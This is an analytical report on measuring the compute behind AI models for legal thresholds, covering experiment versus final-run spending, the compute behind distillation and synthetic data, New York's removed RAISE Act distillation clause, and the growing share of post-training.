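Epoch handled this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to see how much the results vary. In each of 50,000 rounds, it drew one utilisation and one price and applied them to every model. A company that pays a high price for chips probably pays it for all its training runs, so separate draws for each model would have let the errors cancel out and made the result look too precise.

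Much of the uncertainty about MiniMax comes from Hailuo 02, a video generation model. Epoch's central estimate for the model is $18 million, with a 90 per cent range of $5 million to $51 million. The top of that range is more than a third of MiniMax's total research and development compute. If Epoch leaves out the Hailuo models, the estimated share of that total that went to final runs drops to 12.2 per cent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That is probably too low, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on research for Hailuo.

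### Problems with the estimates

Epoch matches each year of spending to the models released in the year starting one quarter later, because companies pay for training before they release a model. The one-quarter lag is a rough guess. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 finished training in September 2024, but OpenAI released it in early 2025, more than one quarter later. If a company trains a model during the spending period but releases it after the matching period ends, the cost of the final run is counted with experiments and failed runs. This makes the share for final runs too low, especially at a company that starts larger runs each year.

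Much of the research also serves several models, including future ones. The shares cover a year of a company's work, so dividing one model's cost by its developer's share doesn't reliably give the full cost of developing that model.

Epoch AI's totals are hard to reconcile. Its separate breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's research and development compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million in the table for a full year that includes those months. If the nine-month figure is right, the share for final runs is below 22.6 per cent. The same breakdown lists $183 million for Z.ai in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million for the half-year before. Z.ai may have increased its spending more than fivefold, but a mislabelled period or a difference in what Epoch counted seems at least as likely. Z.ai's total omits hardware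 that the company owns, so its share for final runs might also be lower.

Epoch AI's March 2026 article is also inconsistent about reinforcement learning. Its main text assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage, while its appendix assumes 1 to 10 per cent. The appendix describes the simulation in detail, so its range is probably the one Epoch used. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are 10 per cent and about 3 per cent, so the same operations would cost roughly three times as much under the appendix's assumption. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of a company's final-run costs under the higher range, switching to the lower one would raise a 12 per cent share for final runs to nearly 15 per cent.

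None of these problems is large enough to make final runs the main expense at OpenAI. Even excluding all research compute, final runs come to about $480 million of the $3 billion it spent on training models, or 16 per cent. The conclusion is less certain for MiniMax because it depends heavily on Hailuo.

### From dollars to FLOP

These shares measure spending, while laws set compute thresholds in FLOP. Epoch expects experiments to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because researchers lose time to debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs. If so, a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than one spent on a final run.

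Suppose final runs take 10 per cent of spending, the price per chip-hour is the same for all work, and everything else runs at half the utilisation of the final runs. For every 10 operations in final runs, the other 90 per cent of spending buys only 90 × 0.5 = 45 operations. The final runs' share of FLOP is:

10 ÷ (10 + 45) ≈ 18 per cent

Applying the same calculation to Epoch's three estimates gives:

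| Company | Final runs' share of spending | Share of FLOP if other work has half the utilisation | Share of FLOP if other work has a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 21.9% | 35.9% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 36.9% | 53.9% |

The conversion can therefore matter a lot. For final runs to make up most of OpenAI's FLOP, other work would have to run at less than about a ninth of the final runs' utilisation, which is hard to believe. At MiniMax, a little under a third would be enough.

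Nobody has published the actual utilisation of these companies' experiments. Outsiders can count operations directly only when researchers describe their experiments in enough detail. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) does this for techniques used in five open models, by adding up the compute for every model trained in the paper that introduced each technique. Some papers gave too little information for this, and the method can't include unreported failures.

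### Developers that itemise their own work

The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Tülu, has published much better records than any of the three companies. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip time used to build Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The final runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours. The other 82.2 per cent went to development, including failed runs, tests of data mixtures and searches for good training settings.

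| Stage | All chip-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Further training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Training to prefer the better of two answers | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 91.9% |
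| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

The second row has the most uneven split, with the institute using about 39 hours of chip time to choose the data for every hour of the final training that used it. If it had published a cost for Olmo 3 the way DeepSeek did for V3, counting only the final runs at $2 per hour of chip time, it would have reported about $3 million instead of $16.7 million.

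Morrison and colleagues note that 82.2 per cent falls within the 77 to 90 per cent implied by Epoch's estimates. However, Epoch's estimates include synthetic data, while the 82.2 per cent leaves out 4.9 million chip-hours that the institute used to generate data on a different type of chip. Hours on different types of chip aren't directly comparable, but carbon emissions are. Final runs emitted 647 tonnes, development 2,757 and data generation 675. Development and data generation therefore made up 84 per cent of emissions, which is still within Epoch's range.

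Lower utilisation in experiments would make the gap between development and final runs smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours, not larger as they suggest, because chips that do fewer operations an hour add less to a FLOP total. They measured development at 82.2 per cent of the chip-hours and 80.9 per cent of the energy that the chips used, so the chips drew only about 8 per cent less power on average during development than during final runs. The institute's chips evidently weren't idle for half of their development time. But power is a poor guide to utilisation, because chips generating answers for reinforcement learning run near full power while doing relatively few operations. Companies may also pay for idle time between jobs, which might not appear in a log of individual runs.

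An earlier study of the institute's models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), found a much lower development share. It counted 813 development runs, which emitted 159 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 312 tonnes for the final runs. Development emissions were therefore about half those of final training, or a third of the combined total. The Olmo 3 paper incorrectly gives this share as half of the total, which makes the rise to 82.2 per cent look smaller than it was.

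The 2025 study also counted six unreleased models, which the institute had trained for internal experiments, in the same category as the final runs. These six models used about 84 of the category's 913 megawatt-hours. Counting them as development would raise development's share of the energy from 33 to about 40 per cent.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to added training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. That can only be part of the explanation, because development's share of chip-hours was 68.5 per cent in pre-training alone, well above its share in the earlier study. The institute seems to have experimented more at every stage.

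Older projects fall in between. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the final training run produced about 37 per cent of the project's computing emissions, and intermediate runs, evaluation and similar work produced the rest. The developers of OPT, a Meta model, estimated that experiments roughly doubled its footprint, so the final run accounted for about half of the total.

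The figures vary partly because the sources count different things. The Allen Institute and BLOOM figures cover work on particular models, while the company figures also include basic research and work on models for later years. Final runs should therefore make up a smaller share of the companies' totals, as they do for OpenAI and Z.ai. The units also differ, but this makes little difference for Olmo 3, whose final runs account for about 18 per cent of chip-hours and 19 per cent of emissions when data generation is excluded.

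With that caution, the shares give a rough idea of what DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 might leave out. If V3's final run took the same share of spending as final runs did at the three companies, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. A total of $200 million or more, which the podcasts described by Huxiu seemed to suggest, would require a share below 3 per cent. That is possible if the total includes years of earlier research or chip purchases, but it is far below any estimate for a year of compute spending.

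### Newer figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic filed publicly for a share listing in October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the expense went to serving customers and most went to research and development, which puts research and development at no less than about $4.5 billion in six months. Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that the company's research and development compute came to $4.1 billion in all of 2025.

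This gives outsiders a much better total for Anthropic than they had before, but calculating the share that went to final runs also requires the training cost of each model the company released. Matching spending to releases is also difficult over six months, because a single long run that crosses the start or end of that period could change the result.

OpenAI has grown so much that its 2024 share may no longer apply. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for serving customers. That is about seven times the total Epoch gives for 2024.

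A company's final training runs don't necessarily grow with its research. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final run was smaller than its predecessor's because OpenAI had found ways to get more from post-training. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch therefore thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, although the final runs alone would suggest that OpenAI was doing less.

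### Pioneers and followers

The case for counting experiments and failed runs is that a company at the frontier can't avoid them. It has many plausible ideas and has to use compute to learn which ones work at scale. A measure of how much effort the company needed should therefore include failed runs as well as successful ones.

The argument against counting a pioneer's failed runs is that the total then greatly overstates how much compute it takes to build such a model, because other companies can reach similar results without repeating the work. They can read the pioneer's publications, hire its staff or study its models, and it helps just to know that something is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months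 of its release. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1.

If companies that follow others need far fewer experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of training on its models' outputs, fits this prediction at 22.6 per cent, although that figure depends heavily on Hailuo. Z.ai's 12.3 per cent is close to OpenAI's share and doesn't clearly fit. Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies and the estimates are so uncertain. Both Chinese companies still spent far more on other work than on final runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to run their own experiments.

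Epoch AI cites training compute estimates of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and, much more speculatively, 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1. Both figures cover only the training of the models themselves, so the tenfold gap doesn't measure how many experiments DeepSeek was able to skip.

Both arguments can be right, as a hypothetical example of two companies shows. A pioneer uses 90 units of compute on experiments and 10 on its final run. A follower learns from the pioneer's results, uses 20 units on experiments and then trains an equally good model with 10.

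| Count | Pioneer | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 10 | 10 |
| All development | 100 | 30 |

A government that wants to know how soon other companies could build such a model needs the follower's figure of 30. The pioneer's full total is more than three times that figure, and the final run alone, at 10, is only a third of it. The follower's savings are a reason not to use the pioneer's total as a forecast for other companies, but the pioneer still used that much compute, so 10 understates its effort.

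### When AI agents run the experiments

AI systems now do some of this research themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from such work as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. Morrison and colleagues warn that automated research could raise the development share further, because a system that tests training recipes by itself can run a great many.

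The European rule exempts exploratory research on the ground that it helps a model only through what people learn from it. When an AI agent designs an experiment, reads the result and chooses the next one, perhaps no person learns anything. The Commission's stated reason doesn't settle whether the exemption applies to such experiments.

Suppose a developer uses AI agents to prepare a model, with compute in units of 10^24 FLOP and a European threshold of 10:

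| Activity | Compute | Research exempt | Only trial runs exempt | Nothing exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Private training data written by the agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agents' own reasoning and coding | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Trial runs | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

The compute used to generate the training data counts on any reading, because the rule covers private synthetic data regardless of who or what requested it. Whether the trial runs count is more debatable. One argument for exempting them is that a discarded run contributes to the final model in the same way whether a person or an agent reads the result. But when an agent uses the result to build the final model, no person is involved in between, which favours counting the runs, as does the Commission's general principle of covering all compute that contributed to the model's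 capabilities. An agent that tests a thousand recipes and keeps the best one is also doing something close to generating 100 samples and training on the best 10, where the Commission counts all 100.

In older projects, human researchers did the thinking that the agents now do, and no one counted it as compute. The agents' reasoning isn't an experiment, so a strict reader could count it while exempting the trial runs.

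Exempting the research seems the more workable reading for a legal threshold. If the exemption depended on whether a person had learnt something, a developer could qualify by having an employee read a one-page summary of the agents' results. But exempting the research would also exclude a growing part of the work as agents do more of it. A company-wide total would include the agents' compute if the company records it under research and development rather than with the compute for serving customers, which may run the same models on the same chips.

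## The compute behind synthetic data and distillation

The usual reason for leaving experiments out of a compute count is that a failed experiment puts nothing directly into the released model. That reason doesn't cover the compute behind a teacher model, because the teacher's outputs go into the student. Erben and colleagues divide the compute behind synthetic data into three parts: training the model that writes the data, running that model to write it, and training the new model on the result. Using text written by people involves only the third part, while distillation involves all three. For distillation, the European rule counts the second and third parts but exempts the first.

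### The arithmetic of the three costs

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, against six for training, so if the student trains once on every token the teacher writes:

generation ÷ student's training = (2 × teacher's parameters) ÷ (6 × student's parameters)

Generating the text takes as much compute as training the student on it when the teacher is three times the student's size. With a teacher ten times larger than the student, generation takes 20 ÷ 6 ≈ 3.3 times as much compute as training. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, it must generate ten times as much text for the same amount of training, which raises the ratio to about 33. Training on the same text four times would lower it to about 8.

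Both usually take much less compute than the teacher's own training. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a teacher with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then uses it to generate 1 trillion tokens for a student with 7 billion parameters.

| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Generating the data | 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) | 1.4 × 10^23 |
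| Training the student | 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) | 4.2 × 10^22 |

Training the student accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total compute. Even if the developer threw away nine samples in ten, generation would use 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute used to train the teacher.

In real projects, the teacher also has to read its prompts, and it may write long reasoning that the developer cuts before training. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer might keep the best of ten generated answers or the best of 100, so two identical training examples can take very different amounts of compute to produce.

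Models also help prepare data without writing the text that the student model reads. Epoch AI mentions Kimi K2, whose developers used other models to build practice environments for post-training, including the tools, tasks and grading rules. Developers also use models to judge the quality of existing text. A model that grades every page of a web crawl uses two operations per parameter for each token, including tokens on pages the developer later discards.

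### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and then the software picks one. Suppose a teacher is continuing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 80 per cent, Sydney 15 per cent and everything else 5 per cent. A student trained on the teacher's text usually gets only "Canberra", but training on the full probabilities also teaches it that Sydney is a fairly plausible mistake.

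In the first case, training reduces −log q(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote and q(w) is the probability the student gave it. In the second, it reduces

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher continued the same sentence thousands of times, the average of the first quantity would approach the second. Text therefore carries the same information in the long run, but with much more noise, and a student generally needs more of it.

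The teacher uses about the same number of operations per token whether it writes new text or reads existing text. But a developer that wants the teacher's probabilities can have it read existing text, which leaves no samples to reject. With a teacher ten times larger than the student, the ratio then stays at 3.3 instead of rising to 33.

The distillation methods open to a developer depend on its access to the teacher model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* distinguishes "white-box" distillation, where the developer has the teacher's parameters, from "black-box" distillation, where it can only send questions and collect answers. A company can do either with its own models, but it can normally get only text from a competitor's closed model.

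Erben and colleagues, who exclude reusable text, would count the compute for running a teacher that supplies probabilities, because they regard these as specific to the student. But the probabilities depend on the student only when the student generates the text and the teacher then scores it. If the teacher processes a fixed set of documents instead, the developer could save the probabilities and reuse them to train a second student with the same vocabulary.

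### What developers have spent on generation

Microsoft trained phi-4, a language model known for its unusually large share of synthetic data, partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Epoch AI had to estimate the figure because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size.

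A quarter is still far below 3.3. If the teacher was ten times larger than phi-4, the generated tokens could have been only about 7.5 per cent of phi-4's training tokens, since 0.075 × 3.3 ≈ 0.25. Because phi-4 was built largely on synthetic data, that would mean either that it trained on the same generated text many times or that the teacher did less arithmetic per token than is generally assumed.

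In a 2026 example with published measurements, generating Olmo 3's data caused slightly more carbon emissions than its final training runs, although the ratio of data generation to final training is probably lower in FLOP. At the low end, making fine-tuning data took only about 3 per cent of R1's chip-hours.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is an extreme case of data generation using more compute than training. It learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched many possible continuations to improve on its network's first guess, and the network then trained on the improved choice. Erben and colleagues give about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP for producing each move and 10^11 for training on it, a ratio of 540 to one, so counting only the training step would miss 99.8 per cent of the compute.

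AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data, so there was no separate teacher model whose training compute had to be added. A language model that learns from its own samples starts with a ratio of generation to training compute of one to three, and would have to discard all but one in about 1,600 samples to reach AlphaGo Zero's ratio. Search is a compute-intensive way to make data, but if a developer used it heavily for a language model, generation could also account for almost all of the total compute.

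The teacher's training matters most when a company makes a whole family of models. Meta distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI. It notes that one of them, Maverick, was technically "codistilled", which usually means that teacher and student train at the same time. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google distills its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. Neither source says how much compute was used to train the teachers, which would probably be the largest of the three amounts of compute in both families.

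### How much compute a teacher can save

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that developers who reuse an existing model can match its capabilities with up to about ten times less compute. The estimate covers distillation and two reinforcement learning techniques. In "kickstarting", trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which may eventually outperform them. In "reincarnation", developers use earlier agents to train a new one quickly.

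| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| TinyBERT, distilled from BERT | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher |
| Orca, trained on outputs from ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| MiniMA, distilled from a Llama 2 model | 50 times less compute |
| Kickstarting | Same performance in 9.58 times fewer steps |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier agent, 2 to 5 times to surpass it |
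| Distilled and ordinary language models at equal performance | 60 per cent less compute |

The first three rows are weak evidence that distillation saves compute at equal capability. A student ten times smaller than its teacher is usually also worse, and an ordinary model of the student's size would also have taken less compute to train than the teacher. Measuring the saving requires comparing a distilled model with an ordinary one that performs equally well. Only the last row does this for language models, and its 60 per cent reduction in compute is a saving of 2.5 times, not ten. The two reinforcement learning results also compare equal performance, but for agents that learn specific tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments they draw on weren't designed to measure these savings.

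Two later publications discuss further experiments, which support different conclusions. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. Like the first three rows, this comparison doesn't show how well an undistilled model of the same size would have done, so it doesn't establish that distillation cut compute more than thirtyfold.

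Erben and colleagues describe experiments with GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics. Developers had previously needed models with around 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. With fine-tuning on good synthetic data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of its original training compute, and models with 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent. Erben and colleagues add that small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones across different subjects.

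The saving therefore seems to be very large for a narrow skill and much smaller for general ability. None of these experiments involved a student model near the frontier, so ten is best read as a rough upper figure for general ability, and 2.5 is better supported.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose dividing the legal threshold by ten whenever a developer uses one of these techniques, which would lower the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. An adjustment based on a 2.5-fold saving would lower it only to 4 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, would exceed the 10^24 threshold but not the higher one. Its teacher directly influenced only its post-training, but a rule that applies to any use of a teacher would treat it like a model that learned everything from one.

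Their other, simpler proposal is to also cover the student whenever the teacher exceeds the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. This would close a gap they illustrate with an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses to make a student below it. They admit that the gap depends on how carefully regulators check for unreleased models.

All these savings also leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Training DistilBERT took one-thirtieth of the compute used to train BERT, so training both took 3 per cent more than training BERT alone. A developer that already has a teacher saves compute on its next model, but one that has to train the teacher first saves compute only after making several students.

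### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly had a law that treated distilled models much as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in December 2025. It defined two kinds of frontier model. The first took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. The second was any model made by knowledge distillation from a model of the first kind, with compute that cost more than $5 million.

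The Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The definition covers training on the larger model's text as well as on its output probabilities. It probably doesn't cover reinforcement learning in which the larger model only scores the smaller model's attempts, because that isn't supervised learning.

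The $5 million floor applied only to the final training run, so it left out the compute for running the teacher. At the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 7-billion-parameter student in the earlier example would have cost about $70,000, far too little to reach the floor.

According to Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the clause was meant to bring companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way, under the law. It probably wouldn't have worked. The Act placed its duties on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million on final training runs of frontier models. A company whose distilled models cost as much as V3 would have needed about 18 of them to qualify. The teacher also had to exceed 10^26 operations, and Pistillo and Villalobos wrote at the end of 2024 that no known model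 had done so. By that account, neither V3 nor R1 could have had a teacher large enough for the clause to apply. The clause would mostly have added smaller models from companies that the law already covered.

Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that removed the clause before it took effect, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York now shares California's definition of a frontier model. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) notes that this definition doesn't explicitly cover distilled models. A distilled model still counts as a frontier model if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

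The published reasons for the change are general. In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A longer passage quoted in the same firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) discusses safety frameworks, incident reports and a new state office, but not distillation. The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) don't explain the removal either. Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) because it would reduce inconsistency among state rules.

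The clause seems to have disappeared as a side effect of the negotiations. Hochul had reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or veto it, and the sponsor, Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise that kept several of the original provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents but not the distillation clause. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained that the governor's side "just let China off the hook", which overstates what the clause would have done about Chinese companies.

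The amended law's definition, like California's, leaves some room to argue that a teacher's compute counts, but that argument is harder to make now that legislators have deleted the only words about teachers.

### When the teacher belongs to another company

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Just Security reports. OpenAI made similar allegations about DeepSeek to a congressional committee. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused.

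Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method" that companies routinely apply to their own models. OpenAI and others sell tools for distilling their models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The Institute for Law & AI questions the common assumption that unauthorised distillation is a form of theft. Whether the distillation was lawful doesn't affect the compute count, because the student model learns the same things from an answer whether its developer paid for it or obtained it under a false name.

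The compute for generating the 16 million exchanges was probably modest. Suppose each contained 2,000 tokens and the model used 200 billion parameters for each token. Both numbers are guesses. The total would be:

2 × (200 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^6 × 2,000) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 0.4 per cent of V3's training compute, spread over three companies. Even if the guesses are ten times too low, a student model's total would hardly change. But the answers may be worth far more than their share of compute suggests because, as CNAS notes, a developer that chooses its own questions can target particular skills. If outside teachers matter to a count, it is because of the compute used to train them.

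The compute used to train a teacher model counts toward the development effort of the company that trained it. Anthropic trained Claude to serve its own customers and would have done so even if MiniMax had never queried it, so adding that compute to MiniMax's total would credit MiniMax with work it avoided. When a company trains a teacher mainly to improve its own student models, the teacher's training is part of the effort of developing those students. Larger Gemini models fall between these cases because Google offers them as products and also uses them as teachers.

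When compute is used to measure capability, it makes no difference who owns the teacher model. Erben and colleagues warn against an artificial distinction between companies that generate synthetic data themselves and those that get it elsewhere. A threshold that counted only a developer's own teachers would create this distinction and give developers a reason to use a competitor's model instead of their own.

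Counting outside teachers in full is impractical, though, because their compute is usually secret and a developer may use many of them. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed. Erben and colleagues add that even with complete records, nobody has a reliable way to convert a teacher's training compute into an improvement in the student. If a student copies only a teacher's style of answering, adding 10^26 FLOP to the student's total would be a very poor indicator of what the student can do.

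### One teacher with ten students

A developer can use the same teacher model to train many students. If each student's total includes the teacher's training compute, adding the totals for ten students counts that compute ten times, and the sum is far higher than the compute actually used.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses 100 units of compute, each 10^24 FLOP, to train a teacher model that it never releases. It then makes ten student models, using 5 units on each for data generation and training, which brings the total to 150 units. The European threshold is 10 units.

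| Treatment of the teacher | First student | Each later student | Sum for the ten students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Add it to every student | 105 | 105 | 1,050 |
| Count it once, with the first student | 105 | 5 | 150 |
| Share it equally | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| List it on a separate line | 5, teacher 100 | 5, teacher 100 | 50, plus 100 once |

Leaving out the teacher's compute avoids double counting, but the published figures then cover only a third of the total. Counting it once, with the first student, makes the total correct but puts that student far over the threshold while the other nine stay below it. A developer could release its weakest student first so that the teacher's compute is counted there. The rule from Erben and colleagues that counts a shared base once applies only within a single merged model, so it doesn't help with ten separate students.

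Dividing the teacher's compute equally among its students also gives the right sum, but the shares change whenever the company makes another student. The first student would be assigned 105 units at release and 15 after the tenth student is made. With twenty students, each would be assigned 100 ÷ 20 + 5 = 10 units and none would exceed the threshold, so a company could stay under the threshold by making more models. Dividing the teacher's compute in proportion to the number of tokens each student learned from would be fairer, but the shares would still change with every new student.

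Of these options, listing the teacher's compute on a separate line is best for public disclosure. Each student's report gives the student's own 5 units and names the teacher with its 100. Readers who want the company's total can add up the students and count each named teacher once, while readers interested in one model can see all the compute behind it. Developers would need to use the same name for a teacher in every report. They would also need to set a minimum level of use for listing a teacher, or a student trained on a few hundred of a teacher's answers would have to list it just as a student trained on a trillion of its tokens would.

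Double counting is a weaker objection for legal thresholds, because they don't require anyone to add up compute across students. New York's original clause and the simpler proposal from Pistillo and Villalobos both avoid it. They depend on whether the teacher's compute exceeded the threshold, without adding it to the student's. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, the law would cover all ten students in the example, since the teacher's 100 units are well above the threshold of 10. New York's cost floor would have exempted the cheapest students, which is a reasonable way to keep small projects out.

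Teachers often have teachers of their own, as with DeepSeek's alternating V3 and R1 models. If teacher compute is listed on separate lines, each report has to name only the direct teachers, and readers can trace earlier ones as far as the records go. When the teacher is another company's model, the line might give a name but no number, and a regulator could still see that the student's own figure is incomplete. A company that got its training data through fraudulent accounts is unlikely to list the teacher.

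## Post-training and reinforcement learning

A developer could once leave post-training out of its compute figure and barely change the total. Epoch AI puts pre-training at 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when European legislators were drafting the AI Act. Erben and colleagues estimate the share for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta fine-tuned it on example answers for about 9,000 steps. Assuming 16,000 examples a step and 1,000 tokens an example, this took:

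6 × (405 × 10^9) × 1,000 × 16,000 × 9,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

Pre-training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so fine-tuning added about 1 per cent. The number of examples is a guess, but even a tenfold error would leave fine-tuning within the 30 per cent margin that the European rule allows.

### How much the share has grown

Reasoning models made post-training more important, but the best-known figure for its compute is too high. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts R1's reinforcement learning at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. DeepSeek later reported 142,000 chip-hours for training R1-Zero and R1, which would come to only about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP even if the chips ran constantly at the 16-bit peak speed that Epoch AI uses for them. At the 5 to 20 per cent utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, the total would be roughly 1 to 3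 per cent of V3's pre-training compute.

Other reasoning models of 2025 used even less compute for reinforcement learning relative to their base models. Nvidia spent 140,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1 per cent of the compute behind the Llama model it started from. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01 per cent. Both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other models (R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini), so some of the compute behind these abilities was spent on those other models. By December 2025, DeepSeek's post-training compute for its V3.2 model was more than 10 per cent of the pre-training compute.

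The highest figures from 2026 come from Cursor, an American programming software company. It built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's statement that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. The newsletter article *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of the compute at 85 per cent for the next version, Composer 2.5.

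| Model | Later training | Compared with the base model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on examples | About 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | Probably 1 to 3% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | Over 10% |
| Composer 2 | All of Cursor's training | About 3 times |
| Composer 2.5 | All of Cursor's training | About 5.7 times |

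Cursor's figures need some caution. The company had left Kimi out of its launch announcement and gave the one-quarter figure after users noticed, so it had a reason to stress its own contribution. Cursor's training also includes further pre-training on code, as its *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions, so not all of it is reinforcement learning. Still, counting only the base model's pre-training would miss three quarters of Composer 2's compute.

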